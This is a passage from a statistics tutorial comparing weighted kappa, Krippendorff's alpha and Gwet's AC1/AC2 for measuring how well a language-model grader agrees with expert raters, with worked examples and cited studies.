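Exact agreement nearly doubles, but quadratic kappa stays the same because in all three tables the squared distances add up to 22 and the total expected after a shuffle is 44. Warrens proves that extra matches in the middle category leave quadratic kappa unchanged whenever the number of categories is odd and one of the raters uses the scale symmetrically, giving the lowest grade as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on. That rater's mean is then exactly in the middle of the scale, so these matches add nothing to either total.

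Warrens also shows that quadratic kappa is 0 if reversing the order of the table's rows, or of its columns, leaves the table unchanged. In two such tables of 30 items each, the raters match on 3 items in the first and 20 in the second. Quadratic kappa is 0 for both, while linear kappa is −0.14 for the first and 0.20 for the second.

These results count less against quadratic kappa if the aim is to measure reliability. In the table with 20 matches, 17 are on the middle category. When the second rater gives a 1, the first rater's grades have the same distribution as when the second rater gives a 3. The raters agree somewhat about which items are average, but not at all about which are good and which are bad. A quadratic kappa of 0 is a defensible description of that pattern, but a poor description of how often the raters agree. Warrens recommends linear kappa for anyone who wants a single index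 of agreement on an ordinal scale.

A four-point scale has no middle category, so the theorem about middle matches doesn't apply to the hundred-answer table, but a weaker version of the effect remains. Adding 50 answers that both raters grade 2 and 50 that both grade 3 would raise exact agreement from 0.63 to 0.82 and linear kappa from 0.65 to 0.77, but quadratic kappa only from 0.78 to 0.83.

Quadratic kappa can also be high for a very coarse grader. Suppose a model always places an answer in the same half of the scale as the expert does (1 or 2, or 3 or 4), but picks at random between the two grades in that half. Against the expert grades in the hundred-answer table, it would match on about 50 answers and miss by one category on the others. Its quadratic kappa would be about 0.783, the same as that of the original model, which matches on 63. Its linear kappa would be lower, at 0.58 instead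 of 0.65. Unlike the original model, the random picker never misses by two categories. A researcher who thinks this makes up for the 13 lost matches should use quadratic weights.

### The number of categories

Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa can be expected to rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, while linear kappa seems to be less sensitive. Merging categories in the hundred-answer table shows the same pattern:

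| Categories | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two (1–2, 3–4) | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Three (1, 2, 3–4) | 0.661 | 0.747 |
| Four (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.649 | 0.783 |

The underlying judgments are the same in every row. A finer scale gives the raters more opportunities to differ by one category, but it also makes larger differences possible, and squaring gives those a large share of the expected disagreement. On the four-point scale, if the answers were shuffled, differences of three categories would make up only 8% of the pairs but 35% of the expected disagreement under quadratic weights.

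This makes it risky to compare quadratic kappas between studies that use different scales. A model with a quadratic kappa of 0.78 on a ten-point scale may well be a worse grader than one with 0.75 on a three-point scale. Linear kappa has the same problem to a lesser degree, as the table shows.

### Would a correlation do instead?

De Raadt and colleagues compared seven coefficients: unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa, the intraclass correlation described above, and the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. They simulated 80,000 pairs of raters who each graded 200 items on a five-point scale, and counted two coefficients as leading to the same conclusion if their values were within 0.10 of each other.

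Quadratic kappa and the Pearson correlation led to the same conclusion in more than 98% of the simulations. Linear and quadratic kappa never led to the same conclusion when agreement was high, and did so in only 14% to 31% of cases when agreement was moderate. Results were similar in real data from 21 pairs of pathologists, where quadratic kappa was within 0.10 of the Pearson correlation for 15 pairs but never within 0.10 of linear kappa.

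They conclude that quadratic kappa behaves much like a correlation, and they recommend using the Pearson correlation when the size of disagreements matters. All statistical software includes it, and hardly anyone disputes its use, whereas several methodologists object to weighted kappa.

This is bad advice for checking a model grader. The two coefficients were close because the simulated raters had similar standards, with mean ratings that differed by at most about 0.6 of a category. The coefficients differ more when the raters' standards do. One pair of pathologists in the same study had mean ratings of 2.65 and 1.76, and their Pearson correlation was 0.57, their quadratic kappa 0.40 and their linear kappa 0.29. A model can easily be that much more lenient than an expert, and detecting such a difference is one of the main reasons to compare them.

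The recommendation doesn't avoid the choice of weights either. As de Raadt and colleagues mention, the Pearson correlation is a special case of weighted kappa. Its disagreement weights are the squared differences between the two raters' grades, after both sets of grades are rescaled to the same mean and spread. Switching to it amounts to choosing quadratic weights and ignoring all differences in strictness.

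### Unequal steps and custom weights

Linear and quadratic weights both assume that the categories are equally spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. Cohen's method needs disagreement weights on a ratio scale, so that a disagreement with weight 2 is twice as bad as one with weight 1. The order of the categories alone does not determine these weights.

For linear kappa, the assumption of equal spacing is fairly harmless in the hundred-answer table. If the step from 2 to 3 were twice as wide as the other two, every disagreement about whether a grade is above 2 would count double, and kappa would be 1 − 55 / 162.7 = 0.662 instead of 0.649. Changing the widths of the steps only changes how much each yes/no question contributes to the average, so kappa must lie between the lowest and highest yes/no kappas, 0.608 and 0.691. The assumption would matter more for the two pathologists,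 whose yes/no kappas are further apart.

A researcher who has good reason to think that one step on the scale matters more than the others can build that into the weights. Warrens describes a scheme by Cicchetti for three-category scales whose first category is an absence, such as no disability, moderate disability and severe disability. Confusing none with moderate gets a disagreement weight of 2, moderate with severe gets 1, and none with severe gets 3. The same idea would suit a grading scale on which 1 means that the answer is wrong and the higher grades describe how good a correct answer is. According to Warrens, few researchers use Cicchetti's weights.

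Custom weights can also depend on the direction of the error. Cohen noted that giving mirror-image cells different weights makes weighted kappa suitable for measuring validity, where one rater serves as the standard. If passing a bad answer is worse than failing a good one, the weights can penalize grades above the expert's twice as heavily as grades the same distance below. In the hundred-answer table, this lowers linear kappa only from 0.649 to 0.635, because shuffled grades are often too high as well, so the expected penalty rises along with the observed one.

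Soeken and Prescott (1986) and Tinsley and Weiss (2000), both cited by De Raadt and colleagues, advise against weighted kappa because the weights are usually arbitrary and can distort the results. Studies with different weights are also hard to compare. Unweighted kappa doesn't solve these real problems, because it is the special case in which all disagreements count equally. For grades from poor to excellent, that is less plausible than either linear or quadratic weights. Equal weights make sense on an ordinal scale only when all disagreements have equally serious consequences, as Vanbelle says can happen in medical diagnosis.

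### Choosing before seeing the data

Van Oest advises researchers to choose the weights before collecting data and to base them on the situation, but a verbal description of the situation can be hard to translate into weights. The paper recommends low powers, such as the square root, when even minor disagreements are serious. Van Oest's example is teachers regrading exams, where differences of one step are normal but larger ones quickly become unacceptable, which sounds more like a reason for a high power.

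A good way to choose weights is to decide how many misses by one category would be as bad as a single miss by three. On a four-point scale, the number is one for unweighted kappa, three for linear kappa and nine for quadratic kappa. Someone checking a grader of medical advice might accept nine near misses to avoid one dangerous answer graded as excellent. For most grading of ordinary text, three seems closer to what people would say, which favors linear weights.

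Vanbelle recommends reporting both coefficients because they describe different features of the disagreements. In one of her examples, two pairs of raters have the same linear kappa of 0.47, but quadratic kappa is 0.45 for one pair and 0.62 for the other. The pair with the lower quadratic kappa has more exact matches but also more large disagreements. If there is room for only one coefficient, she prefers linear kappa because it is easier to interpret, depends less on the number of categories and lacks the odd mathematical properties of quadratic kappa.

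A reasonable rule, to write down before anyone looks at the grades, is the following:

- Use linear kappa as the main result unless there is a specific reason not to.
- Use quadratic kappa as the main result if a large miss is far worse than several small ones, or if later analysis will treat the grades as numbers and depend on their variance.
- Report quadratic kappa as a second figure if earlier studies of the same task used it, as is common in essay scoring.
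- If the grades will feed a yes/no decision with a known pass mark, report the kappa for that decision as well.
- Use custom weights only if someone who knows the task can justify each cost in advance.

Publishing the full agreement table lets readers who disagree with the choice calculate kappa with other weights.

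## How does Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among several raters?

Weighted kappa compares two raters who have graded the same items. Expert panels often have more raters and missing grades. For example, a study may recruit five experts, send each answer to whichever three are free, and lose some grades when experts skip answers. Krippendorff's alpha gives one figure for the whole panel, even when some grades are missing. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, introduced it in 1970 for content analysis, in which trained readers sort material such as newspaper articles and speeches into categories.

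Alpha has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is the average distance between two grades of the same item. The expected disagreement, De, is the average distance between two grades drawn at random from all the grades in the study. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, and 0 if two grades of the same item are, on average, as far apart as two grades drawn at random.

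### Counting pairs of grades

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four observers put twelve units into categories 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 grades are missing. Alpha doesn't depend on which observer gave which grade, so a list of the grades for each unit is enough:

| Units | Grades | Number missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | none |
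| 5 and 9 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | none |
| 7 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | none |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | none |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | none |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | one |
| 10 | 5, 5, 5 | one |
| 11 | 1, 1 | two |
| 12 | 3 | three |

The first step is to list every pair of grades within each unit, in both orders. Unit 2 has the grades 2, 2, 2 and 3, which make twelve ordered pairs: six of 2 with 2, three of 2 with 3, and three of 3 with 2.

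A unit with *m* grades has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so a unit with four grades has twelve pairs and a unit with two grades has two. If every pair counted equally, the four-grade unit would have six times the influence of the two-grade unit, with only twice as many grades. Krippendorff therefore weights each pair by 1/(*m* − 1), so that the weights in a unit add up to *m* and each grade counts once. In unit 2, each pair has a weight of 1/3, so the unit adds 2 to the count for 2 paired with 2, and 1 each to the counts for 2 with 3 and 3 with 2.

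Unit 12 has only one grade, which forms no pairs and so provides no information about agreement. The calculation excludes it from both the observed and the expected disagreement, leaving 40 of the 41 grades.

Adding up the weighted pairs gives the coincidence matrix, a square table that counts how often two categories occur together in the same unit, regardless of which observer chose which:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
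|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| **2** | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| **4** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

An agreement table puts one rater in the rows and another in the columns, whereas a coincidence matrix doesn't separate raters this way, so it is symmetrical and can include any number of them. With two raters and no missing ratings, it is the sum of the agreement table and the same table with its rows and columns swapped. In the hundred-answer table, for example, 8 answers got a 1 from the expert and a 2 from the model, and 5 got the reverse, so both corresponding cells of the coincidence matrix contain 13.

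The cells off the diagonal of Krippendorff's matrix add up to 8. If all disagreements count equally, Do is 8/40 = 0.20. Half of this comes from unit 6, where the four observers chose four different categories.

Because alpha averages over pairs of raters, adding raters doesn't automatically lower it. Some other coefficients count an item as agreed only if every rater gives it the same grade. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (Moss, 2024) compares the two approaches on six psychiatrists' diagnoses of 30 patients. A pairwise coefficient almost identical to alpha comes to 0.43, while one that requires unanimity comes to 0.17, because all six psychiatrists agreed on only five patients.

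### Expected disagreement and small samples

For the expected disagreement, imagine writing the 40 grades on slips of paper and drawing two without putting the first back. The first is a 1 with probability 9/40, and then the second is also a 1 with probability 8/39. Over all five categories, the probability of a match is

(9 × 8 + 13 × 12 + 10 × 9 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (40 × 39) = 0.2205

De is therefore 0.7795, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.7795 = 0.743.

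Alpha corrects for small samples by drawing without replacement. If the first slip went back into the pile, some draws would pair a grade with itself. Such a pair always matches, so De would be too low. Scott's pi includes these pairs. For a complete grid of *n* grades, Moss shows that alpha equals pi, or its extension to several raters, plus (1 − pi)/*n*.

Alpha's small-sample correction to pi is negligible for the 200 grades in the hundred-answer table, where it raises 0.497 to 0.499. It matters more in another of Krippendorff's examples, in which two observers make yes/no judgments about ten items and agree on six. There, pi is 0.048 and alpha is 0.095. The simulations in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* produced very similar values for alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which despite its name extends pi to several raters.

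### How far apart are two grades?

So far, all disagreements have counted equally. Krippendorff calls the rule for how much each disagreement counts a difference function, and it plays the same role as the weights in weighted kappa. Three such functions matter for grading:

- **Nominal:** 0 if the grades match and 1 if they don't.
- **Interval:** the square of the difference between the grades, as in quadratic kappa.
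- **Ordinal:** the square of a distance that depends on how often the raters used the two grades and any grades between them.

To derive the ordinal distance, put all 40 grades from the example in a line from lowest to highest. The nine 1s take places 1 to 9, with an average of 5. The thirteen 2s take places 10 to 22, with an average of 16. The averages for the other categories are 27.5, 35 and 39. The ordinal distance between two grades is the difference between their average places, so it is 11 from 1 to 2, but only 4 from 4 to 5. In general,

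distance from *c* to *k* = half the *c*s + all grades strictly between them + half the *k*s

Do and De are then the average squared distances over the same pairs as before. Alpha for the example is 0.743 with the nominal function, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. It rises because three quarters of the mismatched pairs are only one category apart, compared with about half of the mismatches expected by chance.

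The gap between nominal and ordinal alpha can be much larger. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. They supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.48 with the ratings treated as unordered categories and 0.76 with them treated as ordinal, because most disagreements were by a single step.

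### Rare and unused grades

The ordinal function has a clear advantage for grades such as poor, fair, good and excellent because it uses only their order. Renumbering them 1, 2, 3 and 10 would leave ordinal alpha unchanged but would change interval alpha. The ordinal function also ignores unused categories, so if no rater gave a 3, the distance between 2 and 4 would be the same as if the scale had no 3.

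However, the ordinal distance function replaces the assumption that steps are equal with the assumption that their width depends on how often raters use the grades, which is strange for many grading tasks. Suppose a model and an expert grade 100 medical answers from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent), and their 200 grades include two 1s, ten 2s, 88 3s and 100 4s. The ordinal distance from 3 to 4 is 94, while the distance from 1 to 3 is 55. After squaring, confusing a dangerous answer with a good one counts as about a third as much disagreement as confusing a good answer with an excellent one. With the interval function, it would count as four times as much.

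The distances also change from sample to sample. Alpha will penalize the same disagreement differently in two studies with the same scale and instructions if one has more weak answers. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that such weights have no straightforward interpretation and may make alpha less precise, and proposes fixed ordinal weights instead. On a four-point scale, these amount to penalties of 1, 3 and 6 for misses by one, two and three categories, which are the averages of the linear and quadratic penalties. They would give an alpha of 0.74 for the hundred-answer table.

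The interval function is safer than Krippendorff's ordinal function when the rarest grade is also the most important, even though the scale is ordinal. If raters use all the grades fairly evenly, the choice hardly matters.

The word "ordinal" can also mean different things in different programs. In *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on a package for the statistical language R, Hughes (2021) lists an ordinal function that treats neighboring ranks as equally far apart. This is the same as the interval function and would give 0.849 instead of 0.815 for Krippendorff's example.

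### Alpha and kappa on the hundred-answer table

In the hundred-answer table, the expert and the model together gave 55 ones, 62 twos, 53 threes and 30 fours. The ordinal steps are therefore 58.5, 57.5 and 41.5, so the step from 3 to 4 is somewhat narrower than the others. Alpha and kappa compare as follows:

| Cost of a disagreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0.498 | 0.499 |
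| Number of categories | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| Square of that number | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Square of Krippendorff's ordinal distance | – | 0.781 |

With the same costs, the two coefficients differ by at most 0.002. The costs themselves make a difference of almost 0.3.

The usual versions of alpha and kappa weight disagreements differently. Ordinal alpha uses squared distances and gives 0.781 here, which is close to quadratic kappa and far above the linear kappa of 0.649. If a paper reports an ordinal alpha of 0.78 among its experts and a linear kappa of 0.65 between its model and an expert, the model will look clearly worse than the experts, even though the same grades could produce both figures. The comparison is fair only if both figures use the same weights, so a paper that reports alpha should name its difference function.

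One way to match linear kappa is to calculate alpha from unsquared distances, as in the second row of the table. Hughes warns that this "proves disastrous" because the result is much too low. That is true if the goal is to estimate the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between items. Interval alpha estimates this share under a standard statistical model. If 75% of the variance comes from the items and the grades are normally distributed, interval alpha is about 0.75 in a large sample, while unsquared alpha is about 0.50 because the standard deviation within an item is half of the overall standard deviation.

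The lower figure is wrong only if someone reads it as a share of variance. It is as legitimate as linear kappa as a measure of how much closer together two grades are than expected by chance. Moss prefers unsquared distances for ordinal data, since there is usually no clear reason to care about the squared distance between two ratings rather than the distance itself. A researcher who uses unsquared distances should say so, because most readers will assume that alpha involves squares.

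### Interchangeable raters

Alpha and kappa are nearly equal in the hundred-answer table because the expert and the model have similar marginals. They differ more when one rater is much stricter than the other, because alpha calculates chance disagreement from all the grades pooled together, as Scott's pi does, while kappa uses each rater's marginals separately. With two raters, about half of the random pairs drawn from the pool contain two grades by the same rater, and the difference in strictness doesn't affect these pairs.

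With squared distances, this leads to a simple formula. In a large sample, the expected disagreement is

- for kappa: expert's variance + model's variance + (difference in means)²
- for alpha: expert's variance + model's variance + ½ (difference in means)²

Kappa therefore counts more of the difference in strictness as chance disagreement. The observed disagreement is the same for both coefficients, so alpha is lower.

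The previous section described a model that always grades one point higher than an expert who gives 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Both raters have a variance of 2/3 and their means differ by 1, so the expected disagreement is 2.33 for kappa and 1.83 for alpha. The observed disagreement is 1, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/2.33 = 0.57 and interval alpha is 1 − 1/1.83 = 0.45. With unsquared distances, kappa is 0.18 and alpha is 0.05.

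Alpha is lower than kappa in both cases, but squaring the distances matters about three times as much as the choice between the two coefficients. A researcher worried about a lenient model therefore gains more by leaving the distances unsquared than by switching to alpha. When the raters differ less in strictness, the choice of coefficient barely matters. In the earlier variant of the hundred-answer table, where the model's average grade is half a category above the expert's, interval alpha is 0.69 and quadratic kappa is 0.70.

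Neither alpha nor kappa shows whether disagreement comes from a consistent difference in strictness or from random errors. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this as alpha's main drawback and notes that kappa shares it. An alpha of 0.45 could come from a model that ranks every answer perfectly and needs only a simple correction for strictness, or from one that makes many unpredictable errors.

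Hayes and Krippendorff add that with two raters and no ties, ordinal alpha equals Spearman's rank correlation. Ties are common on a four-point scale, so the two measures can differ, and ordinal alpha can fall when one rater is stricter than the other. For the model that is always one point too high, the rank correlation is 1 and ordinal alpha is 0.48.

### The argument over kappa

Hayes and Krippendorff want alpha to be the standard coefficient for this kind of data. Their argument starts from the view that a reliability study is meant to find out whether other people with the same instructions would produce the same data. On this view, the raters are only examples of the people who might have done the job, and any difference between them, whether consistent or random, is a sign that the data depend on who did the rating.

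By this standard, kappa has the wrong zero point. Its expected agreement is calculated from each rater's own category frequencies, so a consistent difference between raters lowers kappa less than it should. Also, when two pairs of raters have the same exact agreement, the pair with matching marginals has a higher expected agreement, and therefore a lower kappa, than the pair with different marginals. Hayes and Krippendorff describe this as punishing raters for agreeing.

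This argument is convincing for a panel of experts whose grades will serve as a standard. If another panel would have been stricter, the standard is partly arbitrary, and the coefficient should reflect that.

This argument is less convincing for a comparison between a model and an expert, because the two are not interchangeable. The researcher wants to know about a particular model and prompt, and the model's leniency is a stable property that the researcher can measure and perhaps correct. Kappa's zero point also has a clear meaning here, as the average result if the same model's grades were unrelated to the answers. Alpha's zero point mixes comparisons between the model and the expert with comparisons among each rater's own grades, which doesn't match a situation the researcher wants to know about.

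Agreement between raters with different habits should arguably also count for more. If a lenient model and a strict expert both fail an answer, the model's rating is stronger evidence that the answer is poor than the same rating from a model as strict as the expert.

Some criticisms of kappa apply only to the original version. Hayes and Krippendorff list kappa as limited to two raters and unordered categories, but weighted kappa handles ordered categories, and a later extension, Conger's kappa, handles several raters. Gwet calculated Conger's kappa with squared distances for Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper data and got 0.754, compared with an alpha of 0.757.

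Moss clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing fixed raters, where the same identifiable people rate every item, from exchangeable ratings, where it doesn't matter who gave which rating. If ratings are exchangeable, all raters have the same marginals in the long run, so the two ways of defining chance lead to the same true value. Moss still prefers the pooled version in that case because relabeling the raters doesn't change its result. With fixed raters, the two versions can differ, but often don't. For four pathologists who each assessed 50 breast cancer biopsies, Moss found values of 0.594 with separate marginals and 0.589 with pooled ones.

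The deeper objections to chance correction also apply to alpha. Anyone who rejects kappa because raters don't guess at random should reject alpha for the same reason. In the bar-length experiment by Zhao and colleagues, alpha averaged 0.241, almost exactly the same as kappa, and both were below the true reliability.

### What alpha does with missing grades

Alpha's most practical advantage is that it can use data with missing grades without discarding every incomplete item or making up the missing values. Each item contributes the pairs of grades it has, weighted as described above.

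Other coefficients can also be adapted to handle missing grades, but they may weight the units differently. For Krippendorff's twelve units, Gwet reports a multi-rater kappa of 0.763 and a nominal alpha of 0.743. Three units in the calculation lack some grades, and the raters who graded them agree on all three. Gwet's version of kappa counts every unit equally, whereas alpha gives these three less weight because they have fewer grades.

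No weighting can correct for grades that are missing for a reason. Hughes removes unit 6, which received four different grades, from Krippendorff's example, and alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.857. Alpha would have risen just as much if three of the four observers had skipped that unit because it was too difficult, since there would have been no other grade to compare the remaining one with. Experts who are free to skip answers are likely to skip the hard ones, and alpha then measures their agreement on easy answers.

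Assigning answers to experts at random avoids this problem, because which grades are missing then doesn't depend on the answers. If experts do skip answers, the number of grades per answer is worth reporting alongside alpha. A researcher can also check whether experts disagree more on answers with missing grades than on the others, although this check can't include answers with fewer than two grades.

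### Which design calls for which coefficient

Linear kappa is the better choice when one model and one expert have graded the same answers, because the two raters have different roles and no grades are missing. Kappa can also penalize a model more for grading too high than for grading too low. Alpha can't do this, because its coincidence matrix doesn't record which grade came from the model.

Alpha is better than kappa when different experts in a pool grade different answers. Calculating kappa for every pair of experts would be awkward, since some pairs may share only a few answers and others none. Alpha pools the ratings from every answer that more than one expert graded. It also treats the experts as interchangeable, which fits the way they were assigned. The same reasoning applies to crowdworkers and to repeated runs of one model with the same prompt, which really are interchangeable.

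If the same three or four experts grade every answer, both coefficients work. Alpha summarizes their agreement in one number, but the kappas for individual pairs can show that one expert disagrees with all the others. With three experts, there are only three pairs to report.

A single alpha for the experts and a model together is a poor measure of how well the model agrees with the experts, because it also counts the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose five experts agree perfectly and a model assigns grades at random, using each grade as often as they do. Only 5 of the 15 pairs of raters include the model, so alpha for all six is about 0.67. Some researchers would draw tentative conclusions from data with an alpha that high, even though the model's grades contain no information.

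## Why can kappa and alpha be low when raters agree on most items?

Kappa and alpha can both be close to 0 even when two raters give the same grade to more than nine items in ten, if nearly all the grades fall in one category. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* discusses their examples for tables with two categories. Researchers now call it the kappa paradox.

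Skewed grades are common in work with model graders. Few of the documents a search returns are relevant, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* notes that in some safety tests almost every verdict on whether a model refused is "no".

### Ninety-three matches and a kappa of 0.19

Suppose that an expert and a model grade 100 weak answers from 1 to 4, and neither ever gives a 3 or a 4:

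| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: 1** | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| **Expert: 2** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 0.93. But if the model's grades were shuffled, they would still match the expert's on 91.4 answers on average, because almost every pair would be two 1s. The raters disagree on 7 answers, compared with an average of 8.6 after shuffling, so kappa is 1 − 7/8.6 = 0.19. Because only two grades occur, linear and quadratic kappa are also 0.19, and so is alpha with any difference function.

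The table also shows why 0.19 is reasonable. The expert graded four answers 2, and the model gave a 2 to one of them. The model also gave a 2 to four answers that the expert graded 1.

In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same grade, and kappa is exactly 0, as it was for the program that always answers 2. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports two attributes on which raters agreed for 13 of 14 and 14 of 14 items, with a kappa of 0.00 for both. The first value is correct if one rater gave every item the same grade. The second can't be correct, because when two raters match on every item, kappa is 1 if the grades vary and undefined (0 divided by 0) if they don't. Some software prints 0 when kappa is undefined, and a reader may mistake it for a finding.

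### One answer can decide the result

The answer that both raters graded 2 has a large influence on the coefficients. The next table shows what happens if both raters give it a different grade and the other 99 answers stay the same:

| Grade that both give the last answer | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
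| 2 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The observed disagreement is 7 in every row. But when the shared grade is a 4, a shuffle nearly always separates the two 4s and pairs each with a 1. Each of those pairs counts as a disagreement of 3 with linear weights and 9 with quadratic weights, so the expected disagreement rises from 8.6 to 12.6 or 24.2, respectively.

Ordinal alpha barely changes because almost all the grades are 1s, so a 4 is only slightly further from a 1 than a 2 is by Krippendorff's ordinal distance. Interval alpha would be 0.71.

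A quadratic kappa of 0.71 would be considered a good result in many papers, but here it depends on a single answer. Counting how many answers received a grade other than the most common one is useful before quoting any coefficient.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

The most popular remedies are the statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficients, AC1 for unordered categories and its weighted version, AC2, for ordered ones. Gwet's book chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* attributes the paradox to the way kappa calculates expected agreement, which treats every rating as independent of the item. In Gwet's account, raters guess only on hard items, not on easy, "textbook" ones. AC1 is meant to remove the items on which raters agree by chance and give the share of the remaining items on which they agree.

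That requires an estimate of how many items are hard. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain how Gwet calculates it for yes/no ratings. If π is the average share of "yes" ratings, the estimated share of items with at least one random rating is 4π(1 − π). This is 100% when raters say "yes" half the time and 19% when they say "yes" 95% of the time. Gwet treats random ratings as coin flips, so raters match on half of these items by chance, and chance agreement is 2π(1 − π).

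For a scale with *q* categories, Gwet (2014), in *AGREE.COEFF2.R*, a script for calculating agreement coefficients, uses

chance agreement = (sum of all agreement weights) × Σ π(1 − π) / (*q* × (*q* − 1))

where π is now the pooled share of each grade. On a four-point scale, the linear agreement weights are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for distances of 0 to 3, and they add up to 9.33 over the 16 cells of the table. In the first skewed table, the pooled shares are 0.955 and 0.045, so Σ π(1 − π) is 0.086 and chance agreement is 0.067. The observed weighted agreement is 0.93 + 0.07 × 2/3 = 0.977. Therefore

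linear AC2 = (0.977 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067) = 0.975

AC1 for the same table is 0.93, equal to exact agreement to two decimals. As grades become more skewed, AC1's chance term shrinks toward 0, so AC1 approaches exact agreement.

The main weakness is the estimate of guessing, which treats evenly spread grades as a sign of random rating even though they may just mean that the answers vary in quality. For the hundred-answer table, Gwet's approximation implies that on 98% of the answers, at least one rater graded at random. Exact agreement would then be about 0.26, but it is 0.63.

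### A grader that always answers 1

A good way to test AC2 is with a program that doesn't read the answers. It always outputs 1 for the skewed table and 2 for the hundred-answer table.

| Grades compared with the expert's | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | Linear AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skewed table** | | | |
| The model | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.975 |
| The model's grades, shuffled | 0.91 | 0 | 0.969 |
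| Always 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.986 |
| **Hundred-answer table** | | | |
| The model | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| The model's grades, shuffled | 0.26 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Always 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.52 |

In the skewed table, AC2 ranks the program above the model, and shuffling the model's grades costs it only 0.006. This remains true when both the expert and the model give the last answer a 4: the model's AC2 is still 0.975, and the program, which grades the only excellent answer as poor, gets 0.979. (Quadratic weights put the model slightly ahead in that case, by 0.992 to 0.986.)

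The last row is more surprising because those grades aren't skewed. A program that always answers 2 is never more than two categories away from the expert, and its AC2 is 0.52, or 0.74 with quadratic weights. So an AC2 of 0 doesn't mean the same thing as a kappa of 0, and we can't use the same threshold for high agreement with both.

Vach and Gerke explain the pattern by noting that, for yes/no ratings, 2π(1 − π) is how often two unrelated raters with the same marginals would disagree. AC1 therefore subtracts an expected disagreement, whereas kappa subtracts an expected agreement. For a fixed level of exact agreement, kappa falls and AC1 rises as the ratings become more skewed. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible with those marginals, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is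 −0.11.

### Artefact or correct report?

Many researchers treat the low kappa as an artefact. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses in 67 patients that Gwet co-authored, helped make AC1 popular. The same argument appears in recent work on language models. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports exact agreement, AC1 and PABAK (another name for Bennett's S) instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa falls toward 0 in groups of documents where nearly every label is the same, while AC1 still varies. But in such groups AC1 mostly tracks exact agreement, which also varies.

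The best argument for this view is that kappa can change a lot even when the model's accuracy on each grade stays the same. Suppose a model matches the expert on 95% of the answers the expert grades 1 and 95% of those the expert grades 2. If the answers are split evenly between the two grades, kappa is 0.90. If the expert gives only 4% of the answers a 2, kappa is 0.58. The second figure would mislead someone who wants to know how well the model recognizes each grade.

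Vach and Gerke take the opposing view that any reasonable measure has to depend on how common each grade is, because high agreement becomes easier to reach as grades become more skewed. The drop to 0.58 reflects a real difference in how useful the model is. When only 4 answers in 100 deserve a 2, the model correctly gives a 2 to 3.8 of them, but also to 4.8 answers that deserve a 1. More than half of its 2s are therefore wrong, compared with one in twenty when the grades are evenly split.

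The second view is more convincing for a grader whose job is to find the rare cases. Still, a low kappa on skewed grades doesn't prove the grader is bad, because a sample with four answers outside the common grade can't show much about anyone's skill. A high AC2 on the same sample hides this problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of information extraction from court judgments, illustrates how much kappa depends on the material being rated. Kappa varied widely, even falling below 0, on quality ratings that were nearly all the same, and the study reports AC2 for those. Linear kappa was 0.91 on a count that varied from item to item.

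### A legal study that preferred AC2

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested language models as graders at Bloomberg for a system that answers legal questions from retrieved documents. They compared six models with human raters on the relevance of search results for 117 queries, graded from 1 to 4. They conclude that alpha can be misleading when grades are skewed and recommend AC2 together with rank correlations.

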